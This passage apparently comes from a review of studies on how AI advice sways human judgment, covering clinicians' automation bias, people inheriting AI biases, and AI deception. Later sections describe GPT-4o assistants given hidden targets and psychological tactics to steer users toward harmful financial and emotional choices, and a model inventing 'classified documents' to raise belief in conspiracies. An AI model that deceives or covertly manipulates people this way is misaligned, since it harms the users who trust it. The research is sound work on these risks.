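A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating generated by three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers call the cues a nudge, but a rating for each case is also new evidence, because a doctor can use it to decide which recommendations to doubt.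 A general warning would only give her a reason to be more suspicious of all of them.

### Whether explanations help radiologists

A doctor might catch more errors if she could see how the model reached its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 real cases, each from a short description and at least one scan, and typed the answers instead of choosing from a list.

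One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a *differential diagnosis*, which here meant the five most likely conditions in order, each with a short justification. The third was a *chain of thought*, which gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

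| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4's diagnosis | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists giving the same wrong diagnosis when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

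When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its chain of thought agreed with it about as often as those who saw a diagnosis and little else (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. Part of the benefit of showing the chain of thought probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases.

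An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the chain of thought. But when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removed cases in which AI support made more difference. The chain of thought may have helped radiologists recognise correct advice, but the evidence that it protected them from wrong advice is weak.

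The differential diagnosis had the most worrying result. When the first item on the list and its explanation were both wrong, 80% of radiologists in this group gave the same wrong answer, and 63.3% did so even when the explanation was correct. This is worrying because a list of alternatives should remind a doctor that the first answer may be wrong. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, on between four and seven of the 20 cases, and some of those mistakes may have been easier for anyone to make.

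In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first saw a model's answer and later its chain of thought. Biased answers often failed to improve the physicians' diagnoses or made them worse, and showing the reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the estimates were extremely uncertain.

### Suggestions that some doctors could not see

When a doctor gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system, she may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. The study in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) can help to distinguish these cases, because an AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but the doctor saw them in only some.

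Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, the assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. In the other 120, it worked in the background. The doctors could not use any other diagnostic aid and submitted up to three diagnoses at the end.

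The correct diagnosis was among those submitted in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without, after statistical adjustment. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct in 57% and 47.8% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
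| Matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who could not see the AI's wrong suggestions still made the same errors 40% of the time, so the 57% among doctors who could see them is not the rate at which doctors adopted the AI's errors. It is plausible that doctors and the assistant would make the same errors independently, because the assistant's only input was the conversation. If a doctor failed to ask about a symptom, the assistant lacked that information too.

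Seeing the suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by roughly 17 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The doctors may therefore have benefited because the suggestions were right more often than wrong, not because they could tell which ones to accept. For wrong suggestions, the increase was not statistically significant (adjusted estimate 17.0 points, 95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, p = 0.09), so the study is consistent with either a large effect or none.

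The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, and to do harm on the easiest, where it fell by 7.7. Some of this pattern may be an artefact of how Cusacovich and colleagues sorted the cases. They called a case hard if doctors without suggestions did badly on it, and each case had only about three such consultations. By chance, some ordinary cases will have ended up in the hard group, and accuracy on these would appear to improve with AI even if the assistant had no effect. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

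### A trial that found no change in doctors' notes

The best evidence against a large influence comes from real hospitals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two medical centres in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot called PreA, either alone or with help from staff. It asked about symptoms and wrote a report with medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests, which specialists read for an average of 15 seconds before the consultation. For the other patients, specialists saw only age and sex beforehand.

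Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone than when they had not used it. To check whether the reports had also changed the specialists' decisions, the researchers randomly sampled 576 clinical notes from the chatbot groups and 300 from the comparison group. They trained a computer model on two-thirds of the notes to recognise which group a note came from, then tested it on the rest. If specialists had been copying the reports, their notes should have shared features that the model could learn.

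The model did no better than chance (p = 0.81). Its F1 score was 0.57, where F1 combines *precision*, the share of notes it labelled "chatbot" that really were, with *recall*, the share of chatbot notes it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 66% of the notes came from the chatbot groups, so labelling them by coin toss would give a precision of about 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, which also gives an F1 score of 0.57. Separate comparisons of the medical histories, physical examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments found no significant differences either.

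This is good evidence that the specialists, who were responsible for real patients, were not copying the reports wholesale. A consistent change, such as ordering an extra test for most patients, would probably have shown up too. But the researchers showed the report on the patient's phone to guard against copying, so the result may not hold where doctors can paste AI text into their notes.

The test could easily miss errors that affected individual patients. Suppose the chatbot suggests asthma for a patient with heart failure and heart failure for a patient with asthma, and the specialist accepts both suggestions. The notes still contain one diagnosis of each, so a comparison of the two groups looks the same as if both diagnoses had been right. The separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments covered only how many the specialist recorded, not which ones. The trial also included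 no deliberate chatbot errors, so it could not measure what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

The specialists' comments suggest that the reports had some influence on their thinking. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called the chatbot useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. In the chatbot groups, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with the report in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%, while the rest had no recorded diagnosis to compare. The reports could have influenced the specialists, or the chatbot and the specialists could have reached the right answer independently. The researchers could have measured how much agreement to expect without any influence by having the comparison patients use the chatbot too and hiding their reports from the specialists.

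## AI biases that persist in people's own later judgments

In the medical experiments, doctors had the AI suggestion available when they made their decision, so removing the suggestion might end its influence. But people who work with a biased AI system could also learn to make the same kinds of errors and keep making them without it. Correcting or removing the system would then not be enough to stop the errors, and colleagues would attribute them to the person's own judgment.

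### Repeating an AI system's errors without it

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of supposed tissue samples, each with 2,500 cells in two colours. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. The rule was reversed for half the participants. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

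Some participants then saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each sample and believed it came from an AI system. The labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which all carried the label "positive" even though they visibly had more light cells.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten of these 40/60 samples. Students who saw the labels misclassified 2.2 of the ten on average, compared with 0.7 for students who worked alone. Participants in the next two experiments were recruited online and completed a second phase. In one experiment, everyone worked without labels in that phase, while in the other the two groups swapped conditions.

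| Experiment | Group | Errors on 40/60 samples, first phase | Errors on 40/60 samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (199 people) | AI labels, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone in both phases | 6% | 5% |
| 3 (197 people) | AI labels, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then AI labels | 7% | 37% |

Participants made almost no errors on the other samples, so the task was easy and the wrong labels caused most of the trouble. Following them was hard to justify. Suppose someone is right about 94% of 40/60 samples alone, and the labels are right on 50 of 60 samples, or 83%. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, then when the two disagree:

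chance that the label is right = (0.83 × 0.06) / (0.83 × 0.06 + 0.17 × 0.94) ≈ 0.24

Individual participants differed widely from the averages. In the second experiment, the error rate with labels had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so some participants must have followed most of the wrong labels while others followed few or none.

People kept making the errors in the second phase, after the advice had stopped. In the second experiment, those who had seen the labels still made more than three times as many errors as those who had always worked alone. In the third, their error rate hardly fell, even though they were told on screen that the AI was now off.

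The researchers also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify and had never carried a label. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI put an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the category that the wrong labels had favoured, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet seen any labels. The difference was smaller in the second experiment (2.9 versus 2.2).

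Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had stopped examining the samples may have needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. If they were slowly readjusting, their errors should fade as they get used to working alone. Slow readjustment also does not easily explain the pattern on the evenly split samples, so the third experiment points towards learning. The drop from 35% to 18% in the second experiment fits either explanation.

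Some of this learning may have been less careless than it looks, because the disease was invented and participants knew only what the instructions and labels told them. A participant who thought the AI was better than a simple rule at identifying the disease could have concluded that samples just short of half dark also counted as positive. For an evenly split sample, the labels on similar samples were the only clue. The influence was still spurious, because the instructions defined what "positive" meant.

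Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's wrong labels, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The error rate with labels was 37% whether people saw the AI's labels from the start or only after judging 40 samples on their own. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the kidney and child welfare studies, that forming a rule beforehand protects people. However, participants in this study had only practised on other samples, whereas the caseworkers had formed an opinion about the same family before they saw its score. People who must answer each case unaided before seeing advice also form an opinion about that case first.

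### How people and an AI system can amplify a bias

The researchers in those experiments invented the wrong labels. In practice, an AI system often picks up a bias from the human judgments used to train it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to an AI system and back to other people.

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.
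2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. It then classified 65% of new groups as more sad, although again only half were.
3. Another 50 people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. Each time they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own.
4. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's answer gradually became more biased. They chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last.

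The bias grew in the second step because the human judgments were inconsistent. They were right only 63% of the time, so the network often could not predict from the faces what a person would answer. If the faces gave no information about the answers, the network would be right most often by always answering "more sad", because 53% of the answers were "more sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It classified every group of faces as more sad. When they instead trained it on correct labels with 3% switched, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

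In the third step, participants changed their answer on 32.72% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. These changes show the AI's influence on answers about the faces it had just judged. The drift in participants' first answers is a different effect, because they gave those answers before they knew the AI's answer for that group of faces.

To test whether an AI partner affected people differently from a human one, the researchers repeated the process with people in place of the network. In two further versions, they misled participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI. Each version had 50 participants.

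| Real partner | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% in the first block, 61.4% in the last |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5% in the first block, 55.3% in the last |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% in the first block, 54.6% in the last |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 51.5% on average, with no reliable increase |

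Calling the partner an AI roughly doubled or tripled how often people deferred to it. The partner's answers also mattered, since people's judgments shifted more with the real AI than with human partners given the same label. This is partly because the human partners were less biased, having chosen "more sad" 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the AI.

Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be rational for someone who thinks it is better at the task. The network was slightly more accurate than the first group of participants (66% against 63%), so deferring to it in a third of disagreements was not excessive. But its "more sad" answers deserved less trust, because its accuracy and bias together imply that they were right only about 62% of the time, against about 73% for "more happy". Participants could not work this out, because they saw the AI's answers but not the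 correct ones. They may have concluded from the surplus of "more sad" answers that most of the groups of faces were sad. Their reasoning may have been sensible, but the conclusion was false and the surplus gave no good grounds for it.

### An accurate AI and a real image generator

People can also learn to be more accurate from an AI system. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 participants watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. Before seeing an AI's estimate, they decided how much weight to give it. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

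With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates became 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points before they worked with any AI. The algorithm with errors in both directions did not bias their estimates. With the accurate algorithm, the average size of participants' errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The bias and the improvement in accuracy were both larger in follow-up experiments, where 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks and another 50 used only the accurate one. The average bias among people who used the biased algorithm was still only about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's.

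Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had equal influence and conclude that people underestimate the effect of a biased AI. The calculation is shaky because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy. One of their two methods also divides the new bias by the starting bias, which was close to zero on average.

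The researchers then used Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

One hundred people looked at sets of six faces, with one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half then saw 100 screens of the AI-generated images, for 1.5 seconds each, while the rest saw abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% among those who had seen the generated images and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% among the others.

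The images did not come from a survey of financial managers, so they were poor evidence about who does the job. Participants who saw 100 screens of mostly white men could easily have guessed what the researchers were studying, and some may have answered accordingly. Comparing the images with abstract patterns cannot rule this out. Comparing them with equally lopsided photographs chosen by a person would also have shown whether it mattered that the images came from an AI.

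### Recommendations that weaken or reverse a stereotype

The accurate algorithm made people more accurate, and Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested whether AI recommendations can also counteract a social stereotype. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impression. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait was associated with men or women.

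For the first 24 faces, participants had no help and tended to choose typically male traits for men and typically female traits for women. For the next 24, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI analysis of the face. The researchers had actually matched traits to faces in advance, so the recommendations were uninformative.

Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes strengthened participants' bias, while those that contradicted them reversed it, so participants chose more typically male traits for women than for men. In the third and fourth experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short character descriptions, and the results were similar. Descriptions based on neutral traits removed the average bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 was freer to reword the traits.

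A reversed stereotype is as uninformative about a stranger's character as the original, so it doesn't correct it. The neutral descriptions came closer to a correction, but they also gave participants no reason to change their minds about any particular face. This means that influence without good grounds can make judgments fairer.

Allan and colleagues conclude that recommendations against a stereotype are less persuasive than recommendations that support it, but their measure includes the bias that people started with. In the second experiment, participants' bias with AI was 46% as large as the AI's when the recommendations supported the stereotypes and 29% as large when they contradicted them. Equally persuasive recommendations could produce the same figures. If participants began with a bias towards the stereotypes that was 8.5% as large as the AI's, and both kinds of recommendation moved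 them by 37.5% of the AI's bias, they would end up at 46% (37.5 + 8.5) and 29% (37.5 − 8.5).

### How long the influence lasts and whether feedback would correct it

Allan and colleagues measured judgments only while the recommendations were on the screen, so their results show how far a bias can pass from the AI to people, but not whether it persists. Glickman and Sharot's face and dot experiments tested whether earlier advice affected the next judgment, but participants were still working with the AI. The image experiment tested people without the AI, immediately after they saw the pictures. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish how long the effect lasts.

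Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but they tested people on 25 samples in one experiment and 40 in the other, straight after the AI phase, and did not retest them the next day. A bias can also fade with practice. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the first group's share of "more sad" answers fell without any AI, from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the rest.

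Noticing that an AI makes mistakes does not seem enough to stop people from repeating them. In the tissue experiments, 58% of those who had used the AI in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third said they had noticed errors. They may have known that some labels were wrong without realising that all the errors involved one kind of sample.

Vicente and Matute did not test what happens when people learn the correct answer after each case. This feedback would probably have helped, because the AI's errors all involved the same kind of sample and the pattern would soon have become obvious. Many jobs provide much less feedback. If participants in the second experiment had learned the answer for one sample in ten, they would have seen about one of the AI's ten errors. Feedback can also be one-sided. A lender finds out whether approved borrowers repay, but never whether rejected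 applicants would have repaid. A lender who has wrongly learned from an AI system to reject a certain kind of applicant will therefore not discover the mistake from later outcomes.

The tissue task was also much simpler than medicine, with one rule, a few minutes of practice and no patients. Vicente and Matute defend this simplicity because it isolated basic psychological processes and let them be sure that the AI was wrong. The radiologists who received wrong suggestions had years of training, and the most experienced resisted those suggestions best. Training might also protect doctors from learning an AI's errors. But a hospital may use the same system for years, while the participants saw only 40 or 60 labels.

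### How one person's reliance can mislead others

People who never see an AI's output can still be influenced by it through the judgments of those who did. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this mathematically for social media in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. In their model, a platform attaches an AI prediction, such as "probably false", to a news story. Users see the prediction and earlier users' verdicts, form their own impression and add their own verdict.

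Suppose that half of all stories are false, that the AI is right about 85% of them, and that each user's own impression is right 70% of the time. The AI labels a story false, but the first user's impression is that it is true. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the story is false = (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 2.4

That is a 71% chance, so she sensibly posts the verdict "false". She would have posted the same verdict if her impression had agreed with the AI, so others can't tell from her verdict what she noticed in the story. The second user and everyone after him are in the same position.

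After ten users, the page shows ten verdicts of "false", all based on a single AI prediction that puts the odds that they are right at about 6 to 1. A reader who takes them for ten independent judgments, each right 70% of the time, will put the odds at (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. In the 15% of cases where the AI is wrong, all ten users are wrong too.

All ten users reasoned correctly. Only the reader is spuriously influenced, becoming almost certain on evidence that supports 85% confidence. The reader could avoid this error by knowing that all the users had seen the same prediction. That is harder to find out if people keep repeating an AI's errors after they stop using it, as some did in the tissue experiments. Two colleagues who learned their work with the same system might then give the same wrong answer, and a patient who asked both would mistake their answers for independent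 opinions.

A less accurate AI can make it easier for the group to correct the AI's errors. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, a first user whose impression contradicts it puts the odds that it is right at (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7), or about 0.64. She therefore trusts her own impression, and later users learn something new from her verdict. In the model, users eventually settle on the truth in 62% of the cases where this AI is wrong. They never do so when the 85% AI is wrong, although that AI still produces more correct verdicts overall (85% against about 78%).

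Real users depend on the AI less than the model's ideal reasoners do. Lu and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 480 sequences of 11 people judged news stories. On average, people gave the AI's prediction about half the weight of their own impression. About 20% gave it at least equal weight. In the model, that is enough to make the first user follow the AI regardless of their own impression.

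People in this experiment would have done better to rely on the AI more. It was right 75% of the time, while their own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But they also followed its wrong predictions. In those cases, groups that had seen the AI's prediction reached the right verdict well under half the time.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving different users predictions from different AI systems, so that their verdicts don't all rest on one source. In a simulation with an AI that was right 85% of the time, where some users gave it too much weight and others too little, this raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99%. The systems in the simulation made their errors independently. Systems trained on similar data may often be wrong about the same stories, which would make the gain smaller.

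## AI explanations and arguments for false claims and harmful choices

Much of the AI output in the experiments so far was a verdict with little or no argument, such as a label above a tissue sample. Language models can also give reasons, which should help because a person can assess an argument without knowing how often the system is right. But a model can write an argument for a false claim as well as for a true one, and the reader may be unable to tell whether the claim is true.

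### Wrong labels with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an answer from an AI system and could change their mind. Of the participants, 289 saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other 300 also saw a short explanation. The researchers call an answer deceptive if it labels a true headline false or a false headline true. Each participant saw roughly equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers.

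The language model GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", so the researchers could get an argument for or against any headline. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation of why it was true described a nationwide bus tour. The researchers filtered out repetitive and irrelevant explanations, so the ones they used were better than GPT-3's typical output.

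The paper's regression model gives these average ratings after participants had seen the AI's answer:

| AI's answer | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Right label with reasons | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong label with reasons | 2.36 | 2.64 |

Participants still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones when the label was wrong and came without reasons, but they found the false headlines more believable when the wrong label came with reasons.

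Most of the effect came from the label itself. A wrong label lowered the rating of true headlines by about 1 point compared with a right one, and adding reasons lowered it by another 0.25 points, or 6% of the scale's range. The paper reports a larger figure, −0.72, for the effect of deceptive reasons on true headlines, but this is an interaction term. It measures how far the effect of combined conditions departs from the sum of their separate effects, not the total change in belief.

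About half the AI's answers were wrong, so its labels were no evidence of which headlines were true, yet they still influenced participants. Participants could not have known how unreliable the AI was, because they received no feedback and it looked like a fact-checking tool.

Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines. A preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), combines the two groups, so it reports about twice as many participants (1,192) and ratings (23,840). With trivia, wrong labels alone made people believe false statements more than true ones (3.48 against 2.43). Adding reasons made no significant difference, so the extra effect of deceptive reasons appeared only with headlines. Participants may have known less about the trivia and so had less reason to resist a label.

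The trivia results also contain at least one error. Flight recorders are orange, but the researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

### Why deceptive explanations moved people further

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, qualities that other researchers have proposed as reasons false news spreads.

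A simpler explanation is that deceptive answers left people more room to change their ratings. Suppose a participant rates a true headline 4. An honest answer supports a rating of 5, and a deceptive one supports a rating of 1. If she moves halfway towards the rating an answer supports, the honest answer raises her rating by 0.5 and the deceptive one lowers it by 1.5. She gives both answers the same weight, but the deceptive one changes her rating three times as much. The researchers compared changes in points, not how far people moved as a share of the distance they could have moved, so their result does not establish that the deceptive arguments were more convincing.

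Scores on a test of *cognitive reflection*, the ability to resist an obvious but wrong first answer, were not significantly associated with how much deceptive answers influenced people. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, since participants rated their own knowledge and were not tested on it.

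### Explanations that do not support their conclusion

An explanation can fail because its claims are false or because they do not support the conclusion. Danry and colleagues call an explanation *logically valid* when its claims, if true, would guarantee that the AI's label is right.

An AI system might respond to the invented headline "Town library to close on Mondays from March" with "This is true. The library has lent fewer books every year since 2019." The claim about lending may be correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the library might instead buy new books, cut staff or do nothing. The argument would need the further premise that every library with falling loans closes on Mondays, which is absurd.

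Now suppose the system gives this explanation: "This is true. The council has voted to close all its buildings on Mondays from March, and the library is one of them." The explanation is valid even if the AI invented the vote. A reader can spot the gap in the lending argument just by reading it, but she has to look up what the council decided to discover that the vote was invented.

In the experiment, false headlines received an average rating of 2.58 when the deceptive explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues write that invalid deceptive explanations had no effect on belief in false headlines. But their figures suggest that these explanations still had an effect, though a smaller one, because false headlines averaged only about 1.7 after honest answers.

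Even the smaller effect is uncertain. The researchers did not write a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline, so the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe to begin with. The averages also seem to include people who saw only labels, since both are below the 2.64 for people who saw deceptive reasons. People who saw only labels could not have noticed a flaw in an explanation, so the effect on people who saw explanations may have been larger.

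### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices rather than their belief in false headlines. They randomly assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions with one of three assistants, all based on the language model GPT-4o.

Each participant considered three situations from the point of view of an imaginary user. The financial situations were buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes online. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had four options, and the researchers designed one to be best and three to be harmful. In the financial situations, the best option met the user's stated needs and budget. The harmful ones were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist,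 an over-budget product with too many features, and a product with a low initial price but continuing fees. In the emotional situations, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. The neutral assistant was instructed to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, none for the best option and 50 for either of the other two. A third assistant had the same target and a list of psychological tactics. All three received the participant's scores on a personality test.

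| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant in financial decisions, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the assistant with a hidden aim. With either set of figures, the hidden aim added at least 26 percentage points. The comparison with the neutral assistant is needed because people also switched to harmful options after talking to an assistant meant to help them. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant had its own biases. Some participants may also have disagreed with the researchers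 about which option was best.

The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches, but it may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim. Most participants still called both assistants helpful.

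The assistant with tactics rarely invented facts. Sabour and colleagues classified 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones as using fabricated information. Its most common tactic was "pleasure induction", used in 29.8% of financial replies and 45.8% of emotional ones. Concern about this kind of covert steering is one reason the European Union banned certain manipulative AI techniques.

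As with decisions made after seeing a risk score, a switch could reflect a change in factual beliefs, in priorities or in both. In the financial situations, though, the imaginary user had stated a budget and a list of needs, which set a standard for the priorities. Participants could see the budget, the needs and a description of each option. A switch to a product that exceeded the budget is therefore better evidence of spurious influence than belief in a headline that nobody could check. The standard is less firm for the emotional situations, where avoiding a friend for a few days might sometimes be wise.

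All the situations were hypothetical, so participants risked neither money nor friendships and had little reason to read the options closely or resist a persuasive assistant. They were also judging what would suit an invented person, and might have defended their own budget more firmly. A real shopper could search for reviews or ask someone else, and the products had no brand names to help people recognise a dubious offer. But real users may talk to an assistant for months and come to trust it. For ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, who might have been easier to influence.

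### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theory

In the studies by Danry and Sabour, the deceptive AI pushed people away from answers the researchers considered correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how far the same model could move people towards or away from believing conspiracies.

In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose initial ratings were between 25% and 75%, and randomly assigned each to a conversation in which GPT-4o argued for or against the theory. One participant gave an initial rating of 49% to a theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model told this person about "classified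 documents" and laboratory findings, and the rating rose to 99%.

The first experiment used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the second and third used the standard version. The model was allowed to lie and invent evidence in the first two experiments, but was told to make accurate and truthful arguments in the third. Another AI system with internet access rated the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100.

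| Experiment | Change in belief: arguing for | Change in belief: arguing against | Accuracy of claims: for | Accuracy of claims: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safeguards, free to lie | +13.7 points | −12.1 points | 70 | 79 |
| 2: standard model, free to lie | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| 3: standard model, told to be truthful | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 | 91 |

When the model could lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively, on average, as it argued against them. The standard safeguards made no significant difference. In the first experiment, however, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

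The instruction to be truthful more than halved the effect of arguing for a theory, partly because the model stopped doing as it was told. In about 15% of these conversations it did not really argue for the theory, and where this happened, belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The change in the other 85% or so, *r*, follows from the overall average:

0.854*r* + 0.146 × (−14.4) = 4.8

*r* ≈ 8.1

When the model did argue for the theory using mostly accurate claims, it still raised belief by 8.1 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues call this a 67% reduction, but 8.1 is about 68% of 11.9, so their figure appears to be the share of the effect that remained.

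A model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out important facts, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*. A man selling a car palters if he truthfully says that it has new tyres and passed its last inspection, but does not mention that it has since been in a flood. Even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, its arguments for a theory raised belief in that theory by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

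### Whether a correction undoes the effect

If participants had heard arguments for a theory, the researchers told them after the conversation that the AI might have misled them. These participants then talked to another AI assistant, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up lower than it had been at the start, by 5.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second.

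The correction therefore more than reversed the average effect, but conditions were very favourable: it came immediately, the researchers vouched for it, and the assistant had a precise account of what each person had heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get such help. Participants may also have lowered their rating because the researchers had made clear which answer they considered right. Because the correction came so quickly, the experiments could not show how long the new beliefs would have lasted without it.

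### Detail and a confident tone

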